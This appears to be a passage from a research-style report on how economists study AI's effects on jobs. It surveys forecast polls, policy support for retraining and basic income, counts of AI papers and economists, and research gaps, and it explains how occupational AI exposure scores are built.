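The average economist in the survey therefore gave a fairly similar prospect, which included capable robots, a higher probability than Becker's 10 percent, and over about five years instead of his ten. The median economist gave it exactly 10 percent. Economists who volunteer for an eight-hour survey about AI may take it more seriously than their colleagues do, but those surveyed mostly accept Becker's premise and disagree about what would follow.

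| Economists' median forecast | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 61.0% | 58.3% | about 59% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment, ages 20 to 24 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

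Growth averaged 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, so the economists' overall forecast for 2030 is for almost no change. Even in the rapid scenario, they forecast an economy familiar to Americans. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent between 1992 and 2001, according to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The AI experts expected more growth, reaching 5.3 percent by 2050 in the rapid scenario, but that is still far below 30 percent.

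The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent in January 2025 and would fall even without AI as the population ages. To isolate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario in 2050 (55.0 percent) with the slow one (59.2 percent). The 4.2-point gap, applied to about 270 million people aged 16 and over, comes to 11 million, which they round down to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that the two scenarios would probably differ in ways other than AI.

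The medians don't show how uncertain the economists are. In the rapid scenario, their combined forecasts imply about a 14 percent chance that labor force participation will be below 45 percent in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce. Economists therefore feel least sure about the scenario in which research would be most valuable.

Their most common written explanation for modest growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, which is similar to the historical argument. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

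Cunningham had argued that forecasters mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve and largely agree about the economics. To test this, Karger and colleagues split the variation in the economists' forecasts of 2030 growth by source. More than four-fifths came from each economist's own uncertainty. Differences between economists' forecasts for the same AI scenario accounted for another 16 percent, and differences in how likely they thought each scenario was accounted for only 0.3 percent. For labour force participation in 2050, these two kinds of disagreement accounted for 40 percent and 0.2 percent.

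The odds economists give the rapid scenario have little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect growth to be only 0.7 points higher in that scenario than in the moderate one. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than 7 percent, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Shifting 13 points of probability, the difference between those two figures, from one scenario to the other moves the forecast by less than a tenth of a point. For someone who thinks such AI would make the economy grow by 30 percent a year, the same shift moves the forecast by more than three points. Cunningham's explanation may therefore work better for the disagreement between AI companies and economists than for disagreements among economists. Between AI companies and economists, beliefs about AI's progress and about its economic effect both matter, and each makes the other matter more.

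The survey has weaknesses that bear on this result. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured quite different machines. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be about AI. The survey also displayed past data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards old trends. Opinions about AI were already changing, too. A separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely, though its economic forecasts were hardly different.

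By mid-2026 many economists were a little more pessimistic about the near future. In a poll by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, 52 percent of the economists polled expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the next year, while 35 percent expected a net gain.

### Retraining, basic income and job guarantees

Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues most often supported retraining, with up to $25,000 a year for two years for displaced workers in industries at high risk of automation. About 72 percent of economists and 79 percent of the public supported it. More generous unemployment insurance had the support of 62 percent of economists and 64 percent of the public. The economists expected it to have no effect on growth or participation, but some valued it for keeping society stable. Karger and colleagues cite some evidence for help of this kind.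 A study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, found that it shortened unemployment by nearly four months and raised total earnings by more than $18,000.

The two groups disagreed on broader measures. Thirty-seven percent of economists and 48 percent of the public supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult, funded by a 15 percent value-added tax. The economists predicted that it would cut labour force participation by two percentage points and leave growth unchanged.

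Economists and the public disagreed most about whether the federal government should offer a job paying at least $15 an hour to any adult who wanted one. Fourteen percent of economists supported this, compared with 57 percent of the public. But economists predicted that it would bring more people into the labour force than any other policy in the survey, so they must have had other objections. The public doesn't expect a much worse future than economists do, since its forecasts of growth and participation were close to theirs.

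Economists who expect modest effects will naturally prefer modest remedies. Several wrote that if progress were rapid, AI might displace workers faster than retraining could help them. But Karger and colleagues asked about support for policies without specifying a scenario, so it isn't clear how many economists would back a job guarantee if AI had already surpassed every paralegal.

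## How many economists and papers deal with AI

In June 2026 The Economist wrote that most academic economists "seem oddly uninterested" in studying AI's impact, and that the main work on the subject was shifting away from universities. Cochrane, by contrast, sees an enormous outpouring of papers. Figures can support either view, depending on which papers are counted. About one economics paper in twenty mentions AI, but probably no more than one in a hundred is about AI and jobs.

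### Papers that mention AI

In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) made the broadest count. They searched the abstracts of about 77 million papers, published from 1985 to 2022 in 20 academic fields, for terms related to AI. They started with obvious terms such as "machine learning", used software to find related ones, and asked AI experts to prune the list. Nearly 9 percent of all papers from 2022 had at least one of the terms in their abstracts.

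About 5 percent of economics papers engaged with AI, ten times the share five years earlier, according to a tweet quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-engaged economics papers are growing rapidly*.

The large number of papers is weak evidence of how much economists have studied AI's effect on jobs. The data stop in 2022 and ChatGPT came out that November, so hardly any of the papers can be about chatbots. Duede and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish papers that use AI from papers that develop or discuss it. For example, Garg and Fetzer's study of causal claims in economics isn't about AI's effects, but it would probably count as an AI paper because they used a language model to read the papers they studied.

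Another result from Duede and colleagues suggests that many of the economics papers borrowed machine-learning methods. They used software to measure how similar groups of papers are in meaning. Between 1985 and 2023, economics papers that mention AI became 19 percent more similar to AI papers in computer science, while other economics papers became only 1 percent more similar. Duede and colleagues would have expected little change if economists had been studying AI in their discipline's usual way, but borrowing machine-learning methods would produce such a shift.

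### From a thousand papers to a handful

About 50 of every 1,000 economics papers mention AI in the abstract, but some of these only use AI as a research tool. Nobody has measured how many do, but if it is half, about 25 of the 1,000 are about AI's effects.

Ben Greiner, an economist in Vienna, selects new working papers on AI for the online catalogue RePEc, usually every week. RePEc's *Report NEP-AIN-2026-05-25* (2026) lists 21 of them. Judging by their titles, eighteen deal in some way with AI's effects on people, firms or governments, and the other three use AI as a tool or test how it behaves. One of those three is about a tournament in which people beat language models at a strategy game.

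Only three of those eighteen are directly about jobs. Two measure which occupations AI could affect, and one is about how tasks are combined into jobs as automation spreads. Another five are on related subjects, such as solo entrepreneurs and the role of race and disability in AI hiring decisions. If the same proportions applied to our 25, about four would be directly about jobs, or about eleven including related subjects.

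| Papers kept | Number left | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| All economics papers | 1,000 | Starting point |
| Mention AI in the abstract | 50 | Duede and colleagues, data to 2022 |
| About AI's effects | 25 | Invented: half of the 50 only use AI |
| About jobs, read generously | 11 | 8 of 18 papers in RePEc's May 2026 list |
| About jobs, read strictly | 4 | 3 of 18 papers in the same list |

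The table combines an old share, one week's list and a guess, so it isn't an estimate of the size of the field. Still, two people looking at the same papers could quote figures as different as 50 in a thousand and 4 in a thousand.

The share of journal articles about AI is also low. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Are Economists Open to AI?*, used software to sort 53,585 articles from leading economics and finance journals into 32 topics, and 495 of them, less than 1 percent, fell under AI. Only family business had fewer, with 458, while labour and wages had 1,549. Each article went into a single topic, so some of the labour articles may also be about AI. The collection includes older articles, which lowers the share further.

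Counts of papers also depend on the search terms. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a study of ways to measure AI exposure, collects research abstracts with four searches, each of which requires a technology word and a labour word, such as "AI" and "employment" or "robots" and "wages". A computer science paper on software that screens job applicants could easily qualify, but a paper called "Large language models and the earnings of paralegals" might not, because the searches use "LLM" and don't include "earnings". The searches also cover only journal articles and reviews, which probably leaves out many working papers, where most research on a subject this new is still found.

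Searching full texts instead of abstracts would also count papers that only disclose using AI to write or code, and such disclosures are becoming more common. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found them in no NBER papers from the second half of 2022, in 14 percent from the first half of 2026, and in 18 percent from the second half so far. For *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) had language models read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 NBER working papers issued from 2018 to October 2026. Wallsten found such statements in about 5 percent of papers. Averaging the other study's half-yearly figures from 2023 onwards gives about 7 percent, so the two counts of the same series don't quite match.

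Wallsten's own paper would pass every filter in the table, since it is about whether AI is replacing research assistants. The share of NBER papers that thank a research assistant fell from 40 percent before ChatGPT to 37 percent after it, though Wallsten warns that the share reflects customs about whom to thank as well as whom economists hire. A count of university research would still leave the paper out, because Wallsten runs a think tank, the Technology Policy Institute.

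The total number of economics papers is also growing. According to a post by Goldsmith-Pinkham in the newsletter paulgp, the number of new economics papers on arXiv, an online archive, grew by 14 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and by 19 percent a year from 2024 to 2026. The number of NBER papers grew by 5 percent and then 9 percent a year over the same periods. At the more recent arXiv rate, a subject needs almost a fifth more papers each year to keep its share, so a rising number of AI papers does not by itself show that economists are paying more attention to AI.

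### Counting the economists

RePEc also counts authors, and classes one as working on AI if at least five of their papers have appeared in Greiner's lists. For authors whose first paper is less than ten years old, a quarter of their listed papers is enough. By this rule, RePEc counts 129 of its 74,391 registered authors, or about one in 580.

The count includes an economist with five papers on how people play games against chatbots, but not a senior economist with four excellent papers on AI and unemployment. It also excludes authors who haven't registered with RePEc.

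The total also seems to depend on the date of the count. RePEc's *Authors in Artificial Intelligence*, which follows the same rule, lists only 75 names. It leaves out Acemoglu and Autor, who rank first and fourth among the 129. The two pages probably date from different months, and a field this new can add people quickly as they reach their fifth paper.

Many of the 129 work mostly on other subjects. RePEc weights authors by the share of their listed papers that are about AI, and divides the weight if they have several employers. MIT's economics department ranks first among institutions, with two authors whose weights total 0.06 out of a possible 2. The University of Virginia ranks fourth, with two authors whose weights total 1.31. Some of this gap comes from long careers that began well before AI was a popular subject. Even so, the most influential economists of AI may write about it only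 occasionally.

There is no count of economists who work on AI and jobs. If the interests of the 129 matched the papers in the May list, about 20 to 50 of them would work on the subject, but that is a guess. Far more economists are interested in it than specialise in it, since nearly 2,000 people, not all of them economists, signed *We Must Act Now*.

### What economists say anonymously

Becker and Cunningham both complain about reluctance to study AI. Such reluctance is hard to measure in a survey because people may not admit to it. Wang and Ge looked for it on Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum where people discuss research, academic jobs and other topics. From its archive of about eight million posts, they kept the 1.25 million that dealt with academic subjects, dating from 2012 to 2024.

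They used the 53,585 journal articles to define the research topics. Their software measured how close each forum post was in meaning to the articles on AI, on labour and wages, and on the other thirty topics. This finds posts about AI that never use the term. A separate language model, Google's Gemma 3, scored every post from 0 to 1 on openness, curiosity, negative tone and "poisonousness", with 0.5 meaning no clear signal.

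Posts closer to the AI topic were less open, less curious and more negative in tone, though slightly less toxic. Posts about labour and wages were more open. The difference for AI was tiny. A post one standard deviation closer to AI scored at most about 0.01 lower on openness, and the topics and other controls together explained well under 1 percent of the variation.

Compared with 2012, discussion of AI on the forum at first became less open and less curious each year. Openness began to recover in 2018 and was higher from 2022, while curiosity began to recover in 2021 and rose further in 2023 and 2024. If the forum is any guide, economists were warming to AI before ChatGPT's release and continued to afterwards.

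But the forum isn't a good guide to the profession. Nobody knows who writes the posts, how many of the writers are economists, or whether a few people write most of the posts. The mix of users may have changed between 2012 and 2024, which would change the average even if nobody changed their mind. People are also ruder when they are anonymous, and earlier research has documented abuse on the site. Wang and Ge say the archive is not representative and their results describe the posts, not economists in general.

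A second problem is that a post asking whether ChatGPT can write code for an economist counts as being about AI, just as a post about AI and unemployment does. In one 2023 thread, users argued over whether graduate courses should teach generative AI. One thought making it compulsory was nonsense, while another replied that "econ hasn't changed since 1950". The thread is weak evidence of whether these users want to study AI's effect on jobs.

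### Who does the work outside universities

The Economist's claim about a shift away from universities is easier to support with individual examples than with totals. Of the four economists who organised *We Must Act Now*, Korinek is on leave at Anthropic and Cunningham is at METR. Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that Korinek switched from studying financial crises to AI in 2015, which makes him one of the few academics who took up the subject long before it was popular. RePEc ranks him second in the field but still lists him under the University of Virginia, so its ranking overstates the strength of universities.

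AI companies also support economists they don't employ. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute has outside fellows, including Pierre-Alexandre Balland of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Another fellow, the Linux Foundation's chief economist, is studying whether customers get locked in to particular AI suppliers. Microsoft might not like the answer, so companies don't always fund only research that makes them look good.

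Central banks and government agencies are prominent in the field. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is fifth in RePEc's ranking of institutions, and the US Department of Commerce, which includes the Census Bureau, is joint ninth. Between November 2025 and January 2026, research teams at the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69 percent of businesses said they used AI. The Census Bureau's figure for US companies is closer to one in five, but it counts only use in the previous two weeks.

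That survey also shows why academic economics is hard to define. Three of the four teams work at central banks and one at a university, but a count would probably treat their paper as academic because it appeared in the NBER series.

Independent research groups tend to study questions that labour economists don't. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists work on how to track the automation of AI research, and on who should own the capital if machines do most of the labour. It also reports that investment in AI computing infrastructure rose from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of US output by early 2026. METR's measurements of AI's abilities also come from outside universities.

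According to Windfall Trust, the United Kingdom has set up an AI Economics Institute, chaired by the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, to gather evidence and model how AI could affect the whole economy. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and Karen Dynan of Harvard lead an AI measurement project at the NBER, with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

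### Data that universities don't have

Economists have left universities partly because AI companies have data that universities lack. An AI company can see what millions of people ask its models to do, in more detail than any household survey records. It also knows what its next model can do before outsiders can test it. A university economist who wants to know how AI will affect paralegals next year has to guess at something that a company's staff may already have data on.

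Payroll firms such as ADP have monthly records of who was hired, who left and what each employee earned. The Current Population Survey may include only a handful of people of a given age in a given occupation, while a large payroll firm may have data on thousands. But payroll records cover only the employees of the firm's clients, and they usually don't show whether those employees use AI.

Companies have good reasons not to publish much of this data, since chatbot conversations can contain medical details or business secrets, and payroll records are private. But without the data, outsiders can't check the results or look for patterns that the company's researchers didn't report.

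Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on productivity shows how much a result can depend on a company's choices. Using records of what people do with its model Claude, the company estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, objects that Anthropic assumed a task was worth doing with AI if people were already using Claude for it. A paralegal might save five minutes on a draft, then spend those minutes checking it for mistakes. When Anthropic adjusted for tasks where Claude fails and for new bottlenecks, the figure fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 points. Anthropic published these lower figures, but only its staff could check them against the underlying conversations.

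A company's interests could bias its research in either direction. An AI company has a reason to tell investors that its models can do most of a lawyer's work, and a reason to tell legislators that lawyers will keep their jobs. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by lowering every estimate by the same proportion. They also don't know which studies a company decided not to publish.

Korinek's position shows the difficulty for individual economists. Cole reports that Korinek has warned that fully automating AI research could set off explosive growth within three years. Korinek was worried about AI's economic effects long before he joined Anthropic, so there is no reason to think he holds this view because of his employer. But the view would also make an AI company look very valuable, so readers who don't know his history may discount it.

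The conflicts are milder elsewhere but still exist. Central banks don't sell AI, but they have to worry about alarming financial markets. METR needs AI companies to give it access to their models, and people who believe that AI is an emergency are more likely to work there. University economists who want private data also depend on companies, because a company that dislikes a paper can refuse to supply records for the next one. Some, including Brynjolfsson and McAfee, also have their own businesses.

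Becker suggests that economists start by working out which data from the leading AI companies would be most informative, both in principle and in practice. Britain's new institute is attempting something similar. More than thirty firms, including BT, Rolls-Royce and Accenture, have agreed to share data on AI in the workplace. The institute will also take over an existing data partnership with LinkedIn, and it has a working group with Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. If the data reaches university researchers, they could check some of the companies' findings. But sharing is voluntary, and firms about to replace many of their workers with AI may be less willing to take part.

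## Which questions have been studied and which have not

Better access to company data would settle some open questions about AI and jobs. Others remain open mainly because few economists have studied them, and several reviews have tried to identify which ones.

*Mapping the Landscape of the Economics of AI Literature*, from Cambridge, is the largest review. Lucy Hampton, John Lourenze Poquiz and colleagues collected more than 4,600 academic papers and sorted them with a topic model. This software represents each text's meaning as numbers and groups texts with similar numbers, without a list of subjects set in advance. A paper on chatbots and paralegals' pay would probably land near one on chatbots and translators' pay, and far from one on forecasting deliveries. In *Mapping the AI literature*, a one-page summary of the project, Poquiz and Hampton say they drew on journal databases and working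 papers, and used a language model to help screen them.

The papers cluster around supply chains, labour markets and large language models (the systems behind chatbots), especially after ChatGPT's release. However, in the one-page summary, the largest group of published studies was about AI in human resources, which presumably includes software that ranks job applicants. Such studies help employers choose staff, but they don't estimate how many staff employers will want.

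Hampton and colleagues then compared the topics with national AI strategies and laws to see which government concerns economists had neglected. They found little research on how to measure AI's contribution to growth, which industrial policies work, or the economic effects of rules that get stricter as an AI system's risks increase. They also found too little on conflicting national rules and on how privacy laws affect competition. Small firms are also understudied. The one-page summary lists them among the policy priorities, and *AI and the Economy*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, says little is known about how AI will affect them.

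None of the main gaps is about employment, but the method can only find gaps on topics that governments have written about. If few strategies discuss how to respond to a quarter of office workers losing their jobs, the comparison won't show that research on this is missing. Economists may also have written many papers on a topic without answering its main questions.

*Artificial Intelligence in Economics Research* (Bahoo, Goodell and colleagues, 2025) sorts the literature differently, dividing 2,231 articles into five streams, including economic modelling, prediction, and equity and debt markets. Comunale and Manera, in *The Economic Impacts and the Regulation of AI*, reached a conclusion closer to Cambridge's, that regulators have mostly dealt with topics academics haven't explored. This may be because economists have been slow or because governments wrote rules without waiting for evidence.

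### Chandar's list

Chandar's October 2025 list is more useful on jobs because it starts from what workers and governments would want to know. He uses its fourteen short entries to support his remark that the supply of research does not match the demand for it.

Four of the fourteen entries cover what economists had begun to learn. Several teams had found at most small effects on total employment. AI might be reducing entry-level hiring. Measures of exposure to AI had turned out better than their reputation, and researchers were starting to track which kinds of paid work AI was improving at fastest. The other ten entries describe gaps, and the following five matter most for policy.

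Chandar knew of only two studies of employment outside the United States, one British and one Danish. He may have missed a few, since RePEc's *New Economics Papers* (2025) had listed a paper on AI exposure, wages and jobs in Colombia that May. In 2026 Aguirre's *The Empirical Economics of AI*, a catalogue of data sources from the Centre for the Governance of AI, still described international coverage as sparse and most of the good data as American. The survey of executives in four countries adds a little international evidence, but only from rich countries.

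Chandar would start by studying countries where many people work in call centres, possibly using payroll or government records. *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, a 2026 post on the blog olihanney, argues that development economists could be an independent voice on AI policy but lack the evidence. They like to run randomised trials, but no one can randomly assign a technological revolution to some countries and not others.

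Economists also didn't know which occupations would grow. Chandar thinks they could fairly easily use public data to find out which occupations are short of workers, and why. It is harder to work out who should move into them. A receptionist and a software developer could both retrain as nurses, but that may be a poor use of what the developer already knows.

The closest work from 2026 is a paper by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, which estimates how well workers could adapt if they lost their jobs, using measures such as their savings and how easily their skills transfer. According to Agrawal and colleagues, who summarised an earlier version, many of the most exposed workers would adapt well, but about 7.2 million would not, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. A government could use this to decide whom to help first, but would still have to guess which jobs to train them for.

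The evidence on retraining itself is better, because economists have studied workers displaced by earlier technologies. Chandar asks whether AI tutors would change the results. AI may make skills obsolete faster while also helping people learn new ones faster, and he wants schools and companies to run proper trials. Trials in schools would answer only part of the question, since a 50-year-old paralegal with a mortgage learns under different conditions from a pupil. The study of Trade Adjustment Assistance that Karger and colleagues cited in 2026 can't show whether AI tutors would help, because the programme didn't use them.

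Chandar had little evidence on students either. An old survey suggested that some were changing their career plans, and Anthropic had reported that students asked for answers or content with little further engagement in about half of their conversations with its model. He couldn't tell whether students were choosing different subjects or learning less.

Economists know a lot about how much each subject has paid in the past. But Empiricrafting's *Sci-fi economics*, a blog post, points out that applying such studies to the future requires an unstated assumption, presumably that a degree will pay off in 2035 much as it did for earlier graduates. No study from 2026 could have tested this properly, because students who entered American universities in autumn 2023, the first who could choose a subject with ChatGPT in mind, mostly graduate in 2027. Enrolment figures, which Aguirre includes in his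 catalogue, could show sooner whether students are changing subjects.

Chandar's favourite paper on incomes and wealth uses British data. High earners tend to work in occupations more exposed to AI, but wages are a smaller part of their income, so rising share prices could offset lost pay. Lower earners tend to be less exposed, but they rely more on wages and benefits. AI could therefore reduce the pay gap between a lawyer and a cleaner while making the lawyer, who owns shares, relatively richer overall, which a study of wages alone would miss.

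This gap remained in 2026, at least for the economy as a whole. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review published that year by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, found that research on AI's macroeconomic effects still relied mainly on economic models, partly because AI had only recently begun to spread widely. Chandar suggests that economists could meanwhile track the share of leading AI companies' income that goes to staff. If that share fell towards zero, it might be a sign that AI was doing the work of improving itself.

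Some of the smaller gaps he identifies are easy to overlook. In one study he cites, AI improved job applicants' cover letters, but employers learned less about the applicants from them and relied more on reviews of past work. New graduates have few such reviews, so if the same thing happened across the economy, AI could make it harder for them to find work even where it hadn't replaced any tasks.

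### Why labour demand gets most of the attention

According to the Brookings review with the warning about "streetlamp bias", research on AI and the labour market is still at an early stage, the first findings conflict, and most of the research covers only labour demand, meaning the jobs, skills and tasks that employers will pay for.

Labour demand attracts researchers because AI exposure scores and employment figures are both available by occupation. Most studies score occupations by exposure and compare their employment trends, and the next team can do the same with a different score or newer figures. There is no similar table showing how much time AI saves people on housework. The review also warns that researchers and journalists can easily see how exposed their own jobs are, and that this "narrator's bias" could affect how they interpret the findings.

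Labour supply, meaning how much people want to work or are able to, has had much less attention. Economists have a history of underrating it. The review gives the example of the contraceptive pill, which transformed women's education and careers, though few economists would name it among the technologies with the biggest effects on work. Video calls and remote work later helped mothers of young children and people with disabilities to take jobs.

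AI could increase or reduce labour supply. Suppose a paralegal works 20 hours a week because she looks after her father, and an AI system takes over the paperwork for his care, so she asks for 30. If many people do the same, employment rises but pay may fall, because more people are competing for the work. If employment rose because law firms wanted more paralegals, pay would tend to rise too, so job numbers alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart. And if AI makes free time more enjoyable, some people may choose to work less.

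The review also calls for more work on the transition, which could be rough even if nearly everyone who wants a job eventually has one. It finds some reassurance in the data so far, because the mix of occupations had recently been changing at about the same pace as after the arrival of commercial computers in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. Many of the most exposed jobs, such as clerical ones, also aren't concentrated in particular places, so people who lose them may find other work nearby. But this evidence comes from a period when fewer than a fifth of firms used AI.

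The complaint that economists focus too much on labour demand is partly fair, but the greatest danger is that AI will reduce demand for workers. Losing a million office jobs would matter more to most people than changes in housework. Even so, the first good study of AI's effect on labour supply will probably teach economists more than another study of how exposure to AI affects employment.

### The nine "Grand Challenges"

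In their 2025 agenda, Brynjolfsson and colleagues look further ahead, to AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) to at least three to five times its historical average. If that average were 1 percent a year, for example, growth would have to reach 3 to 5 percent. The agenda sets out nine broad challenges, and the table gives one question for each, adapted from the summary by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

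| Challenge | One of its questions |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | How could economists detect an AI-driven explosion in growth early? |
| Innovation | How much scientific discovery will AI automate? |
| Income distribution | Will AI displace most workers, or will demand for labour rise in some areas? |
| Decision-making power | Will one AI system dominate, or will many compete? |
| Geoeconomics | How will AI change the balance of power between states? |
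| Information flows | Could machine-made content swamp what people produce? |
| Safety risks | How do the costs of making AI safe compare with the benefits? |
| Human well-being | Should work stay as important as it is now if machines can do nearly all of it? |
| Transition dynamics | How can societies prepare for a crisis such as sudden mass unemployment? |

The questions about income distribution, well-being and the transition concern workers most directly, but the others matter to them too. For example, a paralegal's wage depends partly on whether one company controls the AI that competes with her, because a monopolist could charge law firms more for it.

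Economists have begun to study most of these challenges. The volume from the September 2025 workshop contains sixteen studies, fewer than two per challenge. In one, Pascual Restrepo models an economy with AGI in which wages may fall to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. In another, Charles Jones's baseline estimate is that it would be worth spending about 16 percent of national output a year to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Betsey Stevenson asks how people would find meaning without paid work, and compares their position with that of women after machines took over much of the housework.

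The organisers asked these economists to assume that very powerful AI exists and to work out the consequences, so the results are only as reliable as their assumptions. This approach is reasonable for a question like Restrepo's, which no data can yet answer. It is less helpful for the transition, because a government needs to know roughly how many people will lose their jobs each year and how long they will be out of work, and a model of the final state doesn't include those numbers.

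### Is economics too narrow?

More research may not help much if economists are asking the wrong questions, and David Spencer, an economist at the University of Leeds, thinks they often are. In *Rethinking the economics of AI* (2026), he argues that economics is too isolated from the other social sciences and misunderstands the value of work.

The standard theory treats work as a cost. People give up leisure for money, so a machine that produces the same income with less work makes them better off. The theory assumes that workers don't mind what they do all day if the pay is right. Spencer objects that people who lose jobs they value lose more than their wages, while those with dreadful jobs might be glad to have a machine take over. He accepts that economists have recently come to see the first point, after finding that unemployment does great harm to people's well-being, but he thinks they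 now overcorrect by treating work as good in general and trying to save as much of it as possible.

This leaves out shorter hours, which Keynes hoped for and unions used to demand. In the task model, six paralegals do the work of ten after the law firm's AI tool cuts weekly paralegal time from 400 hours to 240. The firm could instead keep all ten and have each work 24 hours a week.

At the same hourly rate, each paralegal would lose 40 percent of her pay. To keep weekly pay the same, the firm would have to raise the hourly rate by two-thirds, which would leave no savings on wages to lower fees or raise profits. The result depends on how much bargaining power the paralegals have, and Spencer thinks economists have traditionally ignored power. He would give workers more say over technology, perhaps through joint ownership of firms, and points to Germany, where employees have a formal role in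 running companies.

Spencer's evidence of isolation is weaker than his argument about hours. His main example is a 2023 book by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, which discusses how employers use technology against workers but doesn't cite two well-known 1974 works on the subject, by Harry Braverman and Stephen Marglin. One book's missing references don't show much about a whole discipline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ask whether work should keep its present importance, which is close to the question that Spencer says economists neglect. The Brookings review cites an NBER working paper which found that exposure to AI lengthened people's working hours and made them less satisfied. Economists can evidently measure what he cares about, and this result supports his doubt that technology will shorten the working week on its own.

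Economists work with computer scientists. Neil Thompson told Brookings (2026) that his group at MIT has about 110 researchers, roughly half of them economists and the rest computer scientists and engineers. He wanted the group to be able to say what comes next in AI, as well as write about today's AI. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published the nine-challenge agenda in 2026. These links could help economists develop the theories of how AI will improve that Cunningham says they lack. They do less to meet Spencer's call for economists to read sociologists and critics of capitalism.

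The organisers of the September 2025 workshop think the main problem is that economists do too little research on AI. Brynjolfsson opened it by saying that economists "need to radically increase our attention to AI", and Chandar made a similar point in the remark about supply and demand. This seems right for several of the gaps Chandar identifies. Someone has to obtain payroll records in the Philippines or work out which occupations are short of staff, and existing methods are good enough for both. Spencer's reforms wouldn't speed up this work much.

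A shortage of economists is a weaker explanation for gaps in the research where the data don't exist. Aguirre notes that researchers can rarely link a firm's use of AI to what happens to its workers, and that people who lose their jobs disappear from surveys of employers. Twice as many economists would mostly be competing for the same few datasets. Journals would also still favour convincing estimates of cause, which are easier to produce for call-centre productivity than for a shorter working week that no firm has tried.

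If more economists studied AI's effect on jobs, they would probably fill the gaps in roughly the order that data allow, starting with employment in other rich countries. Spencer's question about hours might come last, although economists could study it without waiting for better AI. Some firms and governments have already shortened the working week, and economists could compare the changes in pay, hiring and output that followed with those in similar places that didn't shorten it.

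## How economists measure which jobs AI affects

Most research on AI and employment depends on exposure scores, because economists rarely know who uses AI at work. A score is fairly easy to build, but two teams with the same employment data can reach opposite conclusions if they use different scores.

### Building a score

The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and the fourth was Daniel Rock. The paper starts with the US government's O*NET database, which then listed 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations.

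Each task then received a score of 1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time a person needs for it with no loss of quality, 0.5 if that would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. People rated O*NET's general work activities and some of the tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated every task using slightly different instructions. People and GPT-4 gave the same rating about two-thirds of the time.

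The last step is an average for each occupation, in which tasks that O*NET calls "core" count twice as much as "supplemental" ones. Here is the calculation for our paralegal's five tasks, with invented ratings and weights:

| Task | Can AI halve the time? | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | Yes, with a chatbot alone | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Researching statutes and past decisions | Yes, with software linked to a legal database | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
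| Meeting clients | No | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Organising exhibits | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Filing papers with the court | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 8 | 3 |

The score is 3 divided by 8, or 0.375. This doesn't mean that AI will do 37.5 percent of the job. If AI exactly halved the time for research and drafting, a case that used to take 20 hours would take 16, a saving of 20 percent. For real paralegals, with their full list of tasks, the 2023 score is 0.53.

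Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of US workers are in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed, and 19 percent in occupations where at least half are. They acknowledged that their human raters knew a lot about language models but came from a narrow range of occupations, and mostly didn't know which job an activity belonged to. Barbers came out as fairly exposed. The researchers also warned that if a list of tasks is a poor description of how people work, the analysis "would largely be invalidated".

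Studies that use the scores haven't always repeated these warnings. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found that studies aimed at policymakers still rely on the 2023 numbers and largely ignore newer methods. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a November paper on working conditions, still uses GPT-4's ratings. Some studies of other countries use them too, although the ratings are based on O*NET's descriptions of American jobs. In Denmark, two economists could study only the occupations with a clear match between the American and international classifications.

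Reusing existing exposure scores is free and makes studies easier to compare. But the 2023 scores reflect what people thought GPT-4 could do, and newer models are much more capable. GPT-4 rates 126 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, while the best model of November 2026 rated 174.

### Different models, different scores

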